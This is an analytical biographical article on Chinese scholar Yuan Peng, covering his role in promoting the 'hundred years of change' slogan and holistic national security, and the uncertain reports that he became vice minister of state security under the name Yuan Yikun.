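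Leonard thinks Yuan's 2016 book brought the phrase to prominence, but this is doubtful because the book's title refers to 400 years, not a century, and Leonard's own figures suggest that Xi was the cause. Very few Chinese articles contained the phrase before 2017. About 3,700 appeared in 2018, and a Chinese database held around 40,000 by the end of 2022. Doshi attributes the official interest to Brexit and Trump's election, which persuaded Beijing that the West was weakening.

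CICIR's reports to the leadership could have carried Yuan's wording to Xi or to Yang's staff, but no source documents this. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, Chinese officials learned from Xi's use of the phrase that the party had reassessed where world history was heading. Scholars then applied it to their own subjects. Zhang, for example, included artificial intelligence and the internet of things. By 2020 Yuan was one of many writers interpreting an official slogan, even if he had helped to start it.

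### His part in "holistic national security"

The second claim is that Yuan developed holistic national security, the doctrine that treats managing political, economic, technological and other risks as a single task. The dates suggest that he did not develop it in the sense of creating it. Xi proposed the doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, which he had set up to coordinate security policy. Yuan was then a specialist on the United States, and no source shows that he helped draft it.

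Party writers say that Xi created the doctrine himself. They would credit the leader in any case, so their account does not rule out help from advisers or from CICIR. But any claim that Yuan contributed needs its own evidence.

On 14 April 2021 a research centre for the "overall national security concept" opened in Beijing, with its secretariat at CICIR and Yuan as secretary general. China Daily's *China sets up new national security research center* (2021), a Xinhua report, lists its tasks as adding to the theory, explaining it in China and abroad, and advising policymakers. According to CCAS's *CICIR sets up research centre for overall national security concept*, the centre's first product was a set of six books that Yuan edited. They related national security to history, geography, culture, the rise of great powers, biosafety and the "hundred years of change", a slogan he had used since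 2009.

A 2022 article written on the centre's behalf and translated by CSIS shows how close this work was to propaganda. The party's Central Propaganda Department had approved the centre, whose stated aims were to be a "theoretical highland", a "propaganda battlefront" and a "talent base". In its first year the centre started a bimonthly journal, *National Security Research*, and CICIR gained the right to train doctoral students in the subject. These were lasting additions to the institute and the clearest results of Yuan's presidency.

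The New York Times called Yuan a "champion" of the doctrine, which is a better word than "developer". But the newspaper described the doctrine too narrowly, as one that casts the United States as the main threat. The centre's article puts the party's absolute leadership first, followed by territory, secure development, the joint handling of old and new kinds of threat, and peaceful development. It directly criticises the United States only over the war in Ukraine.

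Yuan did elaborate one of these points early. At the end of his 2020 essay he wrote that, after forty years of reform, development had to be "secure development". Without security, China might be attacked like an army halfway across a river, or lose its economic gains overnight. In October 2020 the party for the first time wrote the coordination of development and security into the guidelines for a five-year plan. The leadership did not necessarily take the idea from him, even though his essay came first. Asia Society describes joining development and security as a major push of Xi's second term, which began in 2017, and Yuan himself presented his point as a lesson of Xi's doctrine.

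## The reported move to the Ministry of State Security, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 a Hong Kong news report said that Yuan had changed his name to Yuan Yikun (袁亦鲲) and become a vice minister of state security. An official notice could establish that the ministry has a vice minister called Yuan Yikun, but confirming that he is the man foreigners knew as Yuan Peng requires a photograph, a biography or a source who knows him under both names.

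### One report and its repetitions

Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, ran the story on 22 February 2023. Its headline begins with "Hong Kong media", a common way for Chinese-language newspapers to leave responsibility for a story with the outlet that first ran it. The Singapore article gave the claim a much larger readership but does not count as a second source.

Six months later the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, was more cautious. It wrote that a media report in February had "speculated" about the change of name, and that nobody had independently verified the appointment. It also wrote that Yuan "is believed" to have taken the post, without saying who believed it. The institute dated the move to February, apparently because the report came out then, but Yuan could have been appointed weeks or months earlier. In October 2022 the party had promoted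 the minister, Chen Wenqing, to the Politburo and Chen Yixin had replaced him, so a reshuffle of vice ministers that winter would not be surprising.

Intelligence Online, a newsletter about intelligence services, published an article on 2 October 2023 under the headline "Yuan Yi Kun, strategist for Guoanbu's new US approach". (Guoanbu is the ministry's short name in Chinese.) Some references date the article to 10 February 2023, before the Lianhe Zaobao story, which makes it look like an independent first report. The date in its web address shows that they swapped the day and month. The headline uses the new name without qualification and gives Yuan a specific job, which neither the Global Taiwan Institute nor the New York Times does.

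The New York Times article of December 2023, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, states the new name and the post as fact. Its reporters wrote that Yuan "appeared under a new name" early that year, which suggests a public occasion or a document, but they did not identify one. They had interviewed more than two dozen current and former American officials, most of them anonymously, and had read internal documents from Chinese companies and public ones from the ministry. Any of these sources could have confirmed the appointment. But the sentence about Yuan has no attribution, and the reporters may have taken it from the February story. Some later summaries say they did, although the printed text does not mention that story.

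The New York Times article is still better evidence than another repetition of the story. Reporters with that many sources in American intelligence had a good chance of finding out if the story was wrong, and they repeated it without the caution that the Global Taiwan Institute had shown in August. They also used Yuan as an example of how the ministry was "elevating experts on the United States". He is the only such expert they named, so their claim of a wider trend cannot be used to support the report about him.

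### The succession at CICIR

Yuan's presidency of CICIR had ended by early July 2023, when Yang Mingjie (杨明杰) first appeared on the institute's website as president. The page introducing Yang is undated, and the Global Taiwan Institute worked out the timing from his public engagements. In late June he was still using his previous title, director of the Institute of Taiwan Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

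If Yuan joined the ministry by February, more than four months passed before Yang appeared. Yuan may have held both posts during that time, or a deputy may have run the institute. Since CICIR almost certainly belongs to the ministry, either arrangement would have been easy.

Yang's arrival confirms that Yuan left, but not where he went. The likely reason for his departure depends on his year of birth, which is uncertain. If he was born in 1963, as NTI says, he turned 60 in 2023, the usual retirement age for a man at the rank of bureau chief, and retirement alone could explain the change. If he was born in 1967, he was about 56, and a new post is much more likely.

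The Global Taiwan Institute focused more on Yang than on Yuan. It argued that earlier CICIR presidents had all specialised mainly in the United States, and that choosing a man who had just spent six years at a Taiwan studies institute showed Beijing turning its intelligence analysis toward the island. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one appointment. Until 2017 Yang had worked mainly on arms control and Asia-Pacific security, and the Global Taiwan Institute describes his move as a return to CICIR. Yuan had also worked on Taiwan, and CICIR's own centre for Taiwan affairs listed only three staff members in 2023.

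### Earlier presidents who joined the ministry's leadership

Two earlier presidents of CICIR held senior posts in the ministry. Geng Huichang's career is the closer match to Yuan's. He became deputy director of CICIR's American research department in 1985 and was the institute's president from 1990 to 1993. He became a vice minister of state security in September 1998 and was minister from 2007 to 2016. Lu Zhongwei was a vice minister in 2011–12, according to the Global Taiwan Institute.

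The Global Taiwan Institute describes these cases as a "practice" of transferring CICIR presidents to the ministry's leadership, which makes the path sound more regular than it was. Geng became vice minister five years after his presidency ended, and not every president follows this path. The institute's examples do not include Cui Liru, who led CICIR in 2011.

The ministry has chosen vice ministers from among CICIR's scholars before, so the report about Yuan is believable. The same precedents would also have made a false rumour believable, since anyone in Hong Kong guessing at Yuan's next post would have known about Geng and Lu and might well have guessed the same thing.

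If CICIR's president already ranked as a bureau chief in the ministry, the reported move would have raised Yuan by one rank inside the organisation that already employed him, though foreign scholars who had met him at conferences might see it as a leap from academic life into espionage. His responsibilities could still have changed a great deal, since a vice minister may supervise operations as well as research. Apart from the Intelligence Online headline, there is no public indication of what his duties were.

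### Officials with two names

The change of name is strange, but it has a parallel. In July 2020 Xinhua announced that Sun Qingye would be a deputy director of Beijing's new national security office in Hong Kong. State media reported that he had worked for the Ministry of State Security, but gave no other details of his career. In January 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Sun and listed a second name for him, Sun Wenqing. Apple Daily's *Alias of Beijing national security official in Hong Kong unmasked* (2021) identifies this as the name of a 59-year-old former journalist who had been posted to Tokyo for China Youth Daily, a state newspaper.

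Sun's case resembles what the Hong Kong report said about Yuan. Both men were known abroad under one name in a job that involved meeting foreigners, and both then reportedly took a security post under a different given name. But in Sun's case, a government with its own intelligence sources listed both names together in a public document, which appeared to confirm rumours already circulating in Hong Kong. Neither the Global Taiwan Institute nor the New York Times cites comparable evidence for Yuan.

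The purpose of a name change is also unclear. Yuan's face was already well known in Beijing and Washington, so a new name would not fool a foreign intelligence service for long. It might keep his earlier career out of casual internet searches, or it might simply follow the ministry's custom. The reports also assume that Yuan Peng was his original name and Yuan Yikun the new one. This is reasonable, since he was using Yuan Peng by the time he went to Brookings in 2003, but none of his public profiles states which name came first.

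### Official traces

The ministry does not hide all its vice ministers. When China's State Council appointed Dong Jingwei as national security commissioner in Hong Kong in July 2023, its two-line statement left out his previous job. Hong Kong Free Press' *Beijing appoints Dong Jingwei as Hong Kong national security commissioner* (2023) noted that several statements on Chinese government websites had already named Dong Jingwei as a vice minister of state security, who had hosted an event in June 2021. Reporters could link the two roles by matching the name, but they cannot do this for Yuan because his name has reportedly changed.

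A similar statement naming Yuan Yikun, or a notice from a foreign government that had received him, would settle whether the ministry has a vice minister of that name. Foreign interior and security ministries sometimes name the Chinese officials they meet. Neither the Global Taiwan Institute nor the New York Times cites a meeting, delegation or notice that includes the name.

Yuan may appear in one official record, the membership list of the 14th National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory body. Xinhua published the list on 18 January 2023, five weeks before the Lianhe Zaobao story, and biographies of Yuan cite it when they list him as a member. They do not specify which of his two names is on the list or how they ruled out a namesake among more than 2,000 members, so the seat is the least certain item in his public biography.

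The conclusions we can draw from the entry depend on which name it uses. Yuan Peng is a common name that another member could easily share. If an entry under that name is his, he was still using his old name in public in January 2023, and either changed it soon afterward or used both for a time. Yuan Yikun is a much rarer name. An entry under it would show that someone with that name held a public position before the press took notice, but would not prove that he worked for the ministry or had once been called Yuan Peng.

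Under either name, the seat would be weak evidence of what his job is, because both scholars and security officials sit on the conference. Sun Qingye was a member when the United States imposed its sanctions, and Geng Huichang joined after stepping down as minister. The committee's term runs until March 2028, so a member can keep the seat after changing posts or retiring.

### His position as of December 2026

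No public account since the New York Times article of December 2023 has confirmed that Yuan remains in office or reported that he has left. Biographies that still call him a vice minister rely on reports from 2023.

The lack of an announcement in 2023 is only weak evidence against the appointment. The Global Taiwan Institute describes unannounced personnel changes as routine in Chinese intelligence bodies, and Yang's move to CICIR, a much less sensitive post, also went unannounced. For the same reason, the ministry could have replaced Yuan since then without telling the public, so the lack of news that he has stepped down does little to show that he is still there.

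The silence about Yuan becomes somewhat stronger evidence against the reported move as time passes. Greitens observed in 2025 that the ministry had become more visible and prominent, and under Chen Yixin it opened a WeChat social media account to warn the public about foreign threats. Most of this publicity concerns spies and dangers, not the ministry's own staff. Even so, a vice minister who served for nearly four years would probably have left some trace by now, as Dong did.

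A better test would be to check whether Yuan kept publishing and speaking under his old name after early 2023. He probably would have if he had only retired from CICIR, so an abrupt stop would support the report much more strongly than further repetitions of it. Neither the Global Taiwan Institute nor the New York Times mentions checking this.

His age is another reason not to assume he is still in office. Chinese vice ministers usually step down in their early sixties. If Yuan was born in 1963, he reached 63 in 2026 and may well have retired or be about to. If he was born in 1967, he could stay for several more years.

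Yuan probably became a vice minister of state security by early 2023. The New York Times stated it without qualification, his departure from CICIR fits the timing, and Geng and Lu had risen the same way. The new name depends on the same few reports but has fewer precedents, so it is a little less certain than the post. Whether he still holds the post in December 2026 is unknown.
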